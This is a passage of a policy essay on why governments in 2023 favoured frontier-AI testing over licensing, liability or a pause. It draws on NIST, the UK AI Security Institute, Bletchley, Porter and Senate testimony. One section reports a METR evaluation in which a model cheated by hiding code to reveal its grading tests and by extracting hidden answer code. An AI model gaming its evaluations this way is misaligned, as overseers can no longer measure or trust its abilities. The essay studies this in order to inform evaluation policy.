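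NIST managed its share of the work on a shrinking budget. Congress gave it about $1.46 billion for the 2024 fiscal year (NIST, 2024), roughly 10% less than the year before. Both totals include building projects that members of Congress had earmarked for outside bodies, so the drop doesn't measure what happened to AI work. But people familiar with the agency told Axios that it would struggle to complete all its assignments (*Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks*, 2024). It also had a maintenance backlog of nearly $900 million. FedScoop reported that Congress provided up to $10 million to set up an American AI Safety Institute within NIST.

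FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* reports that Locascio told a congressional committee the cuts had forced NIST to "stop hiring and filling gaps", but also said the agency was on course to meet every deadline in the executive order. This fits the capacity explanation well, since an agency that couldn't hire could still write guidance.

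The American institute turned to other parts of the government for hands-on testing. In November 2024 it launched the TRAINS taskforce to pool several agencies' expertise on national security risks, and it worked with the Department of Energy's national laboratories on red teaming, according to Ho and colleagues. So the US government as a whole was less short of expertise than NIST's budget suggests.

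A later president can rescind an executive order, and Trump rescinded Biden's soon after returning to office in January 2025. The institute survived, but a month later Fortune (2025) reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 people at NIST.

### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments and companies discussed testing. The governments were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, together with the EU. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had endorsed the more general Bletchley Declaration the day before but did not join the agreement on testing.

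The result was a chair's statement, not a signed treaty or contract. In *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government, as host, set out what the participants had recognised and planned. The statement gives developers the main responsibility for safety testing. Governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release. These tests should cover national security, public safety and serious harm to society. Governments also planned to invest in their own ability to test, share results with other countries where people would use the model, and work towards common standards.

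Nearly every promise was qualified. Governments would invest "depending on their circumstances", share results where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", and develop shared standards "in due course". The participants did not settle which models governments should test, how long before release a company should provide access, whether testers could fine-tune a model, or what should happen if a model did badly. No company promised in the text to hand over any particular model.

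British officials described the agreement more strongly than that. A UK government press release called it a move away from leaving responsibility for judging safety "solely with the companies". Three months later, Hogarth wrote that nine companies (counting Google and DeepMind as one) had agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. Company leaders may have said this in the room, but the published text is vaguer. The text suited both sides because ministers could announce that governments would test frontier AI, and companies hadn't accepted any duty that a court could enforce.

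### How Britain's capacity grew

Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The table combines figures from three of his reports with the staff count in the AI Safety Institute's fourth report. The three are the Taskforce's first report, Hogarth (2023) in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, and Hogarth (2024) in *AI Safety Institute*.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of experience | Partner organisations |
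|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 | – |
| September 2023 | – | Over 50 | – |
| October 2023 | – | 150 | 11 |
| January–February 2024 | 23 | 168 | Over 20 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | – | – |

A team's combined years of experience is an odd measure of whether a government can test a model, because a team of 23 automatically gains almost two years every month. The number of researchers is more informative. It grew from one to more than 30 in less than a year, which is impressive for a government department, and Hogarth was aiming for 50 to 60 by the end of 2024.

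The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, says that by then it had £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. The £66 million was about eight times what Congress had provided to set up the American institute. Ministers had also promised to maintain the British institute's funding for the rest of the decade, provided it could show a continuing need.

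The institute had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. After about a year, it had published results on four large language models and conducted "several" tests before release, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In December 2025 it drew on two years of testing for its first Frontier AI Trends Report. The report found that models completed about half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, compared with less than 9% two years earlier, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. The institute was still testing new models in 2026, including Claude Mythos 5.

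Access to models may have grown more slowly than the team. The encyclopedia article *AI Safety Institute* mentions an April 2024 news report that many companies had not let the institute test their most advanced models before release. This evidence is second-hand, and it doesn't contradict Hogarth, who had said only that testing had started on models from "leading AI companies". But one would expect this problem when a government needs companies' permission to test their models.

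### What a shortage of staff cannot explain

A shortage of technical staff doesn't explain why governments chose testing over liability. In a liability case, each side hires its own expert witnesses, and a judge who has never trained a model decides between them, much as judges without medical degrees decide cases against surgeons. Liability requires a law and working courts, but not a government team of AI testers. Britain could have made developers strictly liable for certain harms in June 2023, when Rajkumar was the government's only frontier AI researcher.

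The argument applies better to licensing, since an agency that approves models has to be able to judge them. Even there, the shortage of technical staff may matter less than it seems. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that only a few firms build frontier systems, so the law can keep track of them without a "massive near-term boost in state capacity". This concession is more telling because Ball does not favor a central AI regulator and would rather have private bodies certify developers under government supervision.

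The EU also fits this explanation poorly. In 2023 it had no institute for testing frontier models either, but it was writing binding duties for the companies that made them, and it planned to build the capacity to enforce the law after passing it. Britain and the United States could have done the same.

Sunak's speech also suggests that limited technical capacity was not his main reason for holding off on regulation. He first called the refusal to rush "a point of principle", because his government believed in innovation and would always presume in favour of encouraging it. He then introduced a second argument with the words "And in any case", asking how anyone could regulate something they didn't understand. Given that order, he might well have avoided new laws even if the government had employed a hundred AI researchers. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed the second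 argument in comments published by the University of Oxford (2023) on the day of the speech.

Testing is also hard to do well, which makes it a strange choice for a government with few experts. The British institute divides its work into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another week or two testing the model by hand to see what more it can do, sometimes with help from outside specialists. The most serious cases call for full expert red teaming and perhaps an uplift trial with human volunteers, which can take several weeks. The institute may have to fit all of this into the short time before a company releases the model.

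Each tier has its own technical problems. Automated tests are quick but don't resemble real use, so the AI Security Institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. Testers have to write realistic tasks, measure how well people do on them, and check that the grading software marks answers as human experts would. They also have to try different prompts, tools and extra training, since a model may fail a task only because nobody prompted it in the right way. Even with one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world, the institute thought the science "too nascent" to certify that a system was safe.

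Testing suited governments with few technical staff only while companies and non-profits did most of the work. In 2023 the companies ran their own tests and supplied the models, and non-profits such as ARC Evals had already written some of the tasks. A minister could promise to test frontier AI within weeks because so much of this already existed. To check the companies' results itself, Britain had to hire dozens of scarce researchers and commit tens of millions of pounds a year, and it still needed the companies' permission.

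## The view that tests won support because they looked neutral

Some scholars think much of the appeal of testing is that it looks like neutral measurement, which makes decisions easier to defend. A minister who bans a model has to justify the ban to the company, the press and perhaps a court. If the minister asks for a test instead, they can wait for the result and then point to a number that someone else produced.

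### Why distrusted officials turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter thinks political and social pressures created the demand for numbers in government and business, according to Princeton University Press's page for his book *Trust in Numbers*. In his account, officials and professions adopt strict numerical rules when other people don't trust their judgement. The more common explanation is that numbers spread because of their success in physics and chemistry.

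Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, gives the example of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. For years the congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and asked few questions about its calculations. Then a 1936 law allowed a flood-control project only if the Corps found that the benefits exceeded the costs. Electricity companies disliked public dams and railways disliked canals, so both sent people to the hearings to attack the Corps' figures. They made the Corps explain how it predicted freight traffic and why it assumed a particular interest rate. They won few of these disputes, but they made it much harder for the Corps to rely on its engineers' discretion.

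A dispute with the Bureau of Reclamation did more damage. Both the Bureau and the Corps wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive said the choice should depend on whether the dam would do more for irrigation or for flood control. Each agency calculated the benefits differently, and they reached contradictory answers. The fight lasted more than a decade, and in the end a uniform method seemed the only way to avoid another one.

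Porter describes the authority that such methods give economists as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". People let economists influence important decisions because they assume the economists are only following rules.

There was enough distrust around AI in 2023 to produce the same demand. Few Americans trusted either the developers or the government, and Ian Hogarth, who led the British taskforce, wanted a neutral third party to develop the tests. The Corps had given up some freedom to appear neutral, since it could not build a flood-control project that failed its own calculation. But the British institute's tests had no pass mark, and a developer whose model did badly could still release it. Governments and companies therefore got some of the respectability of measurement without being bound by the results, as the Corps had been.

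Numbers also don't reliably create trust. Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, which introduces an interview with Porter, observes that confidence in institutions that claim to be objective has been falling even as data about people's lives accumulates.

Michael Power, who taught accounting at the London School of Economics, worried about a similar spread of audits in Britain in the 1990s. He complained in The Independent that people assumed anyone who questioned an audit was defending secrecy and privilege. This assumption makes audits awkward to oppose. An AI company that refused to let outsiders test its models in 2023 would have faced the same suspicion.

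Power thought businesses and public bodies tended towards fraud and waste without strict outside checks, so he did not want to abolish audits. But he objected that Britain had stretched a narrow idea of audit too far and let it push out other kinds of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones.

### Evaluations and technical standards

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) apply this kind of argument to AI in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*. They think evaluations have gained the authority of technical standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, without going through the process that earned standards that authority. They use NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts in the subject and usually approved by a recognised body.

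For bicycle helmets, a committee of manufacturers, doctors and cyclists might first set a standard for how hard a blow a helmet must absorb, and a laboratory would then test helmets against it. In AI, testing has started before any committee has agreed on a standard. Abdu and Jacobs call this a "sleight of hand" because people then treat the test as if it were the standard.

They argue that the confusion gives evaluations unearned credibility by making them appear stable and objective, produced by the right experts, and equally effective for everyone. But a company can write and release a test without consulting anyone, and it can choose whichever of many competing tests makes its model look best. Authority also passes from specialists in privacy, civil rights and consumer protection to specialists in AI. OpenAI, for example, has cited its own technical work as evidence that it leads on child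 safety, bias and elections.

Abdu and Jacobs admit that standards are less democratic than this contrast may suggest. Since the 1980s, small groups of companies have written some standards faster by leaving everyone else out. Large companies may also push for complicated standards that smaller competitors will struggle to meet. Abdu and Jacobs therefore don't expect formal standards alone to solve the problem. They want governments to make sure that agreement on a standard comes before the test, and that somebody represents the public while the standard is being written.

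Abdu and Jacobs are right that the agreement was missing. The experts at the May 2023 workshop had also complained that nobody had suitable criteria for judging dangerous capability evaluations. It is less clear that anyone chose testing because they mistook it for a standard. Abdu and Jacobs mostly show how companies and officials talk, and many of their examples date from 2024 and 2025. They have one important example from 2023, but they misread it.

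### What Amodei asked Congress to require

On 25 July 2023, four days after the White House commitments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Abdu and Jacobs quote him as saying that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and far behind the testing of aeroplanes and cars. They conclude that he was establishing a need to delay regulation and fund technical research instead.

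The full text, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), doesn't support this. The quoted passage is the last of three recommendations. In the second, Amodei called for a "rigorous battery of safety tests" that new models would have to pass, first while a company was still developing them and again before it released them. He pointed out that the White House commitments covered only some companies, and that a law could require the tests for every model and block the release of any that didn't meet certain standards. He warned that this might slow AI development substantially, but said that a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome".

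Abdu and Jacobs also leave out lines from the middle of the passage that show which standards Amodei meant. Their quotation ends with his remark that funding measurement "makes these rigorous standards meaningful". In the omitted lines, he hoped that controls on the supply of chips and models would give the United States enough breathing room to "impose rigorous standards on our own companies". So he wanted to fund measurement to make binding rules work, and those rules would have applied to his own company.

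A compulsory test with a pass mark is very close to licensing, and far more than Congress or the White House required that year. Like Altman's call for licensing, the request required little of the company, but Amodei isn't a fair example of someone who offered measurement in place of regulation.

Other parts of the testimony fit Abdu and Jacobs's argument better. Amodei compared AI with cars and aeroplanes, and suggested that NIST, a measurement agency, should oversee the process. He gave no date for the law, and his warning that the tests were immature would have helped any senator who wanted to wait. He also made a political judgement within his technical proposal when he said that national security risks should have "top priority", while the tests "could also" cover bias, privacy and copyright. But Abdu and Jacobs go too far when they say he placed the industry's expertise at the centre,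 since he thought it natural for third parties and the government to lead on national security testing.

### The choices inside a test

Amodei's ranking is an example of a choice that measurement can't settle. For every evaluation, someone must have the power to decide which harms to look for, how hard to try to elicit them, and what score counts as dangerous.

The AI Security Institute concentrated on "critical risks with the greatest potential for harm" and on areas where government had special expertise. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it puts rare disasters ahead of smaller, everyday harms. Someone who had lost a job to a biased hiring system might reasonably choose differently. The institute's list of harms changed during its first year, when its societal impacts team began to consider criminal misuse and social destabilisation.

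Testers then have to decide how hard to try to get the model to succeed, including whether to break its safeguards. The AI Security Institute tries harder when it is worried about skilled, well-funded attackers. It said it was still far from finding the most that a determined person could get a model to do. Testers who try too little miss some of the model's skills, but they can also overstate its abilities by practising on the same tasks that count towards the final score.

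Testers also need a baseline to compare the score with. If they compare the model with people, they have to choose novices or experts, decide how much time to give them and whether to allow the internet, and find a way to motivate them. A model that looks dangerous compared with a novice who has an hour and no internet may look unimpressive compared with one who has a week and a search engine.

Even a perfectly accurate score would not settle where to put the threshold. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus correctly. Whether 30 is too many depends on how likely someone is to use the answers, how many people they could kill, and what everyone else would lose without the model. The AI Security Institute planned to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, and it thought governments should have a significant role. It noted that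 27 countries and the EU had recognised such a role at the Seoul summit in 2024.

The people who made these decisions in 2023 were mostly the developers and the evaluators they invited. Most were competent to make them, but the public had no say.

### One model with three scores

A June 2026 test shows how much one of these choices can matter. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the length of tasks an AI model can manage. METR works out how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

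The curve is logistic. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's horizon is *h* hours, the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>), where *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so a model with an 11-hour horizon has a predicted 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person 11 hours, however quickly the model does it.

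METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would mark its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon three times, scoring the cheating differently each time. The last column shows the result under a hypothetical law that bans the release of any model with a horizon of 24 hours or more.

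| How METR scores cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Release allowed |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Release banned |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Release banned |

The model and its answers are the same in every row. OpenAI could legally sell it under the first scoring rule but not under the other two. People who agreed on the first rule could still argue, because the interval under that rule includes 24 hours.

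The estimates vary so much partly because long tasks are scarce. Five months earlier, METR (2026) had increased its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. A few results on those tasks can greatly change the far end of the curve. When METR excluded attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

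A statistician can't choose the right scoring rule without knowing what the law is meant to prevent. If legislators are worried about models replacing human researchers, it makes sense to count cheating as failure, because stealing the answer doesn't show that a model can do the work. But if they are worried about models breaking into computer systems, finding hidden code is a warning sign, and scoring it as a failure would hide the skill they want to detect. Counting it as an ordinary success would also be misleading, since stealing the answer to a week-long task isn't the same as doing a week's work.

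The choice of how to count cheating also affects how companies' products compare. Under the usual rule, which doesn't count cheating as success, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating had counted as success, OpenAI could have advertised a model that handled tasks requiring nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

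METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. It also judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR may well be right, but it relied on expert judgement. The distrusted officials Porter describes turned to numbers to avoid relying on that kind of judgement.

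OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions because of it. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

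### New governments and the same tests

Between July 2024 and January 2025, Britain and the United States both changed government. Their new leaders kept the testing bodies they inherited but gave them different purposes.

Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on 14 February 2025 and dropped its focus on bias. The American institute had described its mission as identifying, measuring and mitigating the risks of advanced AI. On 3 June 2025, the Commerce Department announced that the institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Abdu and Jacobs recount. Evaluations remained central to the center's work.

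That July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for evaluations of national security risks and of whether frontier models protected free speech and "American values". President Trump's officials were more concerned with political bias than with the discrimination that President Biden's officials had wanted testers to look for. Testers could look for political bias in much the same way, by changing the political views in a question and comparing the answers. The plan also said the United States should promote its approach in international standards bodies and counter authoritarian influence. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a well-known AI benchmark, welcomed the plan and described benchmarks as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers".

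This is good evidence that a government can support testing without adopting any particular view of what is dangerous. It is weaker evidence that testing survived because it looked neutral. Trump also rescinded Biden's order requiring some developers to report their red-teaming results, and those reports were as technical as anything the institute did. The most obvious difference is that the reports were compulsory, while companies chose whether to work with the institute, so testing may have survived mainly because it was voluntary. But this is only one comparison, and Trump rescinded the whole order, not just the reporting rules.

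Other policies can also change purpose without disappearing. Abdu and Jacobs mention research on the FDA, which now considers whether its decisions help or hinder innovation, as well as whether medicines are safe and effective. A new government could redirect an AI licensing agency in the same way, so this flexibility doesn't distinguish testing from licensing.

### Whether outsiders can check the result

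Hidden choices are a problem for any method of judging AI, but a published test lets other people find them. Readers know that GPT-5.6 Sol's score depends on how METR treats cheating because METR published all three estimates and explained its rule. If an official had instead called the model acceptable after a private meeting with OpenAI, readers would have had no estimates to compare or recalculate.

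Porter's history supports this defence as well as the criticism. The railways and electricity companies could challenge the Army Corps because it had to produce figures, and their attacks forced it to spell out its methods. The AI Security Institute has made some checking of this kind possible by releasing its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

The institute has also said since its founding that it doesn't declare models safe based on its tests, and it admits that it can't assess risk from the results without a detailed account of how the harm would happen. Abdu and Jacobs's criticism applies better to those who claim more for the tests, such as a company that cites its own scores as proof of its expertise, or ministers who announced more at Bletchley than the text contained.

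Evaluators can be least open about their tests for the most dangerous capabilities. They can publish questions about bias, but it would be reckless to publish a test that explains how to make a nerve agent. Even harmless tasks stop being useful as tests if developers can train their models on the answers. Outsiders therefore have to take some of the most important results on trust, and for these the evaluator's independence matters more than how it calculates the scores.

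## Were licensing, liability and a pause unworkable or unwelcome?

Governments may have passed over licensing, liability and a pause in 2023 largely because tests were too immature and government experts too few for these policies to work. If the policies were workable but companies or politicians stood in the way, self-interest explains more of the choice.

### The licence Altman proposed

At the Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three rules they would make. Altman gave three, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to take the licence away. He would write safety standards around dangerous capability evaluations, including specific tests a model had to pass before release. He would also require independent experts to check that models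 met the standards.

Under this plan, a developer that failed testing would lose its licence. By the end of the year the American government had arranged for testing but not licensing.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the agency should cover. Altman said the easiest way to decide would be by the computing power used in training, but he preferred a list of capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time, and not for "what these models are capable of today". OpenAI could therefore have supported the plan and kept selling GPT-4 without a licence.

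The other two witnesses disagreed about whether to create a new agency. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before a company released a model to 100 million people, and an agency that could recall it afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to let existing regulators control risky uses of AI. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether developers should need a licence, she said "potentially, yes" for some tools. IBM mostly sold AI to other businesses, so rules about uses would have put more of the burden on its customers. But she had a fair point that existing agencies could act sooner than one Congress had yet to create.

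### The researchers' version

That July, 24 researchers and lawyers published the most detailed case for regulating frontier models, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report what they were building, and enforce the standards. They thought voluntary certification would help but probably not be enough. A stronger option was to let a regulator fine developers who broke the rules, and the strongest was to require a licence.

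They described two licences. A deployment licence would work like drug approval, requiring the developer to show that it had met the standards before it released a model widely. A development licence would apply earlier, because thieves might steal a model before release and a company might use a dangerous one internally without selling it. To get this licence, a developer might have to secure its models against theft and assess the risks before each training run. The closest precedents were American rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

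But Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing would be justified only for the riskiest AI, and only if weaker rules seemed inadequate. They wanted governments to invest first in standards, evaluation methods and expert staff, because the models of the day did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety and they worried about burdening developers too soon. They also admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise to put in a law.

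Even people who had designed a licence thought the tests weren't ready, which is some of the best evidence that measurement had to come first. The evidence is not entirely independent, because seven of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would all have needed licences. Still, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public, and a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would not say that.

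### Who opposed licensing

Open-source developers had the most to lose, because they publish a model's weights for anyone to download and modify, and a developer can't easily answer for a model's safety once thousands of strangers have changed it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had given Anderljung and colleagues feedback on their ideas, and a few days after their paper came out he published an essay arguing that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies.

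*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites Howard on the benefits of openness, which lets outsiders find and fix security flaws. It cites the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, for the worry that smaller developers couldn't afford a licence. So the opposition included groups deeply suspicious of the large AI companies.

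Altman tried to answer this objection by telling the senators that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that start-ups and open-source projects needed room to work. A high threshold would have protected most of these smaller developers at first. The two sides really disagreed about open-source developers that caught up with the leaders, which the threshold would no longer have protected.

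Others feared regulatory capture, which happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Marcus warned of a regime that looked strict and changed nothing, while its costs kept small companies out. Senator Josh Hawley said American agencies usually ended up controlled by the people they were meant to watch. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, thought companies would "run circles" around an agency without money and scientists of its own. One exchange at the hearing showed how capture might start. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules, and Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend other people.

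Hawley backed licensing despite his doubts. On 8 September he and Blumenthal announced a framework for a law that would create a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Developers of advanced general-purpose models would have had to register them, test them before release, report harmful incidents and submit to audits. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. A year later the framework was still only a proposal, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which is based on a copy collected in September 2024.

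A licensing law could easily have failed if it used the wrong test for who needed a licence. A rival bill from Graham and Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, would have required licences only from "dominant" platforms, which it defined by their monthly users and annual sales. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT, so a company can launch a very powerful model before it is large enough for such a law to cover it.

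### Whether licensing or auditing could have worked

Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, examined four popular ways to regulate AI and found that all four did badly. For each, they asked whether the necessary technology existed, whether a government could run the scheme, and whether the rule might miss the harm it was aimed at or damage something else that people value.

| Regime | What a developer must do | Technical problem | Institutional problem | Possible side effect |
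|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish facts about its system | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | Agencies need experts to verify it | Some firms bear much more of the cost than others |
| Registration | Tell the government about its system | The criteria, such as size, may not match the risk | There may be too many systems, and some developers will evade the rule | Independent researchers do less work on open models |
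| Licensing | Get permission | It is hard to set a standard for a model with no fixed use | Agencies lack staff, and foreign developers may ignore the rule | Large companies gain market power |
| Auditing | Have someone check its system against a standard | Few agreed standards exist | Auditors may depend on the company | Thorough audits are expensive |

The technical objection to licensing is that general-purpose models are harder to test than other products. A crash test can imitate a real accident because everybody knows what a car is for, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when it goes on sale. The same model might write poems for one customer and give medical advice to another. Companies also update models often, so an agency would have to decide which updates are big enough to need a new licence.

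The objection about uses is weaker for the severe risks that Altman and Anderljung had in mind. An agency doesn't need to know what customers will do with a model to check whether it can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The problem of updates is harder to dismiss, as ARC's experience with GPT-4 showed. But the FDA has some experience with both problems. By August 2024 it had approved 950 medical devices that used AI, and it was exploring a way to approve some later updates in advance. Those devices do much narrower jobs than GPT-4, so this shows only that licensing AI is possible in principle.

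Auditing worked little better. New York City passed a law requiring companies to audit hiring software for bias, then twice delayed enforcement because so many people asked what the audits had to involve. One software company, HireVue, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit but made people sign a non-disclosure agreement to read it. Another, Pymetrics, chose the questions its auditors would answer and had helped lobby for the New York law.

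Older kinds of inspection give little reason to expect quick improvement. American health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to report a major violation. Standards also take a long time to write. NIST and the FBI began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and the United States did not collect all ten fingerprints at every airport and visa office until 2008.

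Infeasibility doesn't explain why governments chose testing over licensing, liability and a pause, because it should have made them hesitate over testing too. They could accept worse tests than a licensing agency could because so little depended on the results. A safety institute that runs a faulty test can report the test's limitations, but an agency that refuses a licence after the same test can expect a lawsuit.

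Much of this evidence comes from hiring software, restaurants and company accounts, so it bears only indirectly on dangerous capability evaluations. Guha and colleagues also preferred some of the four regimes to others. Their November 2023 Stanford HAI brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, favours independent audits with government oversight and reports of harmful incidents. These would let the government learn about risks and check companies' claims "without drastically increasing its capacity". Licensing, by contrast, would need an agency and criteria that could take months or years to set up.

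There is therefore a fairly strong case that a licence based on capabilities was premature in 2023. There is much less evidence that a cruder licence, based on the size of the training run, would have been impossible. Altman called training-run size the easiest trigger, and Biden used it for his reporting rules in October. The evidence that companies blocked licensing is also weak, because Congress never came close enough to passing it for them to need to fight it. Guha and colleagues can't settle this, since they deliberately set aside whether Congress would pass any of the schemes. The simplest reading is that licensing had powerful supporters, but too few of them considered it urgent, and its real technical problems made it easy to put off.

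### Hawley's alternative of letting people sue

At the May hearing, Hawley proposed avoiding regulatory capture by relying on lawsuits rather than a new agency. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Congress could pass a law giving anyone harmed by generative AI the right to take the company to federal court, alone or in a class action.

Altman replied that he thought people could already sue, and that clearer laws would be good. Marcus thought Hawley's plan would make lawyers rich and work too slowly, because a case can take ten years or more. Hawley answered that companies would respond to the threat of lawsuits alone, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. IBM already supported a form of liability that would require companies to take reasonable care.

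Several senators wanted to avoid repeating what they saw as a mistake with social media. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Graham described a mother who warned a company three times that bullies were using its app to torment her child. The child died by suicide, and the mother couldn't sue. Altman said OpenAI was not claiming that Section 230 protected it, and Marcus saw a fundamental difference between reproducing someone else's words and generating new ones.

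In June 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a short bill to make clear that Section 230 immunity does not cover generative AI. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz objected, and a single objection is enough to block such a request. According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, the September framework included the same exclusion, along with a right to sue companies that breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms.

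The short bill would have removed a defence that OpenAI said it wasn't using. It would not have helped victims with the harder problem of proving causation, which means showing that the harm would not have happened without the model. This is easy in some cases, such as when a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine and the patient takes it, because the family can show the court the conversation. But Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia gave much the same pointers for starting a pandemic as the chatbots in a widely reported study. A developer could therefore argue that a terrorist would have managed without its model.

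Suppose 4 in 100 untrained attackers succeed with an ordinary internet search and 6 in 100 succeed with a model. Of the six, about four would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference in any one successful attack is about a third. Civil courts in Britain and the United States usually require proof that something is more likely than not, so on these figures alone the victims would lose, even though the model made successful attacks 50% more common. If *q* is the success rate without the model and *p* the rate with it, the chance is (*p* − *q*)/*p*, which passes one half only when *p* is more than twice *q*. Strict liability would not change this, because victims would still have to prove causation.

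The European Commission tried to make such cases easier to win. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts presume the causal link if a victim showed that the company was at fault and that the link was reasonably likely. Courts could also have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect governments and the European Parliament to agree on it. By then the EU had passed a separate directive that makes producers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. Some kinds of AI liability were therefore workable and politically possible, though that directive covers defective products in general and was not aimed at frontier models.

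Liability was few people's first choice. Hawley wanted it in May but had added a licensing requirement to his proposals by September, and Marcus would only keep it "among the tools". People worried about catastrophic risk saw little value in a remedy that would come only after a catastrophe. Companies could endorse responsibility in general, as Altman did, without supporting a particular bill. The people most likely to gain were future victims, who were hard to organise because they didn't yet know they would be harmed.

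The evidence that liability could have worked is strong for everyday harms, since courts already handle comparable cases about medicines and cars. It is weak for mass-casualty attacks, because causation would be hard to prove and no developer could pay the damages. Opposition also mattered. Cruz's objection is clear evidence of it, but one senator blocking a shortcut to passage doesn't show that a majority would have voted against the bill.

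### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's letter called on every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said outsiders should be able to verify the pause and governments should impose one if the labs didn't act quickly. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. When Hawley described it as a halt to all AI development, Marcus, who had also signed, corrected him. The letter allowed all other AI research to continue and called for more work on making AI safe.

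Marcus's support for the letter was limited. He told Hawley that he took it "spiritually, not literally". He thought companies should not release models to very large numbers of people until they could show that this was safe, but he wasn't sure they needed to stop training. Later in the hearing he agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed to draw attention to the problem. Other signatories may have been more committed, but if some of them saw the letter mainly as a warning, fewer people were ready to campaign for a halt than signed it.

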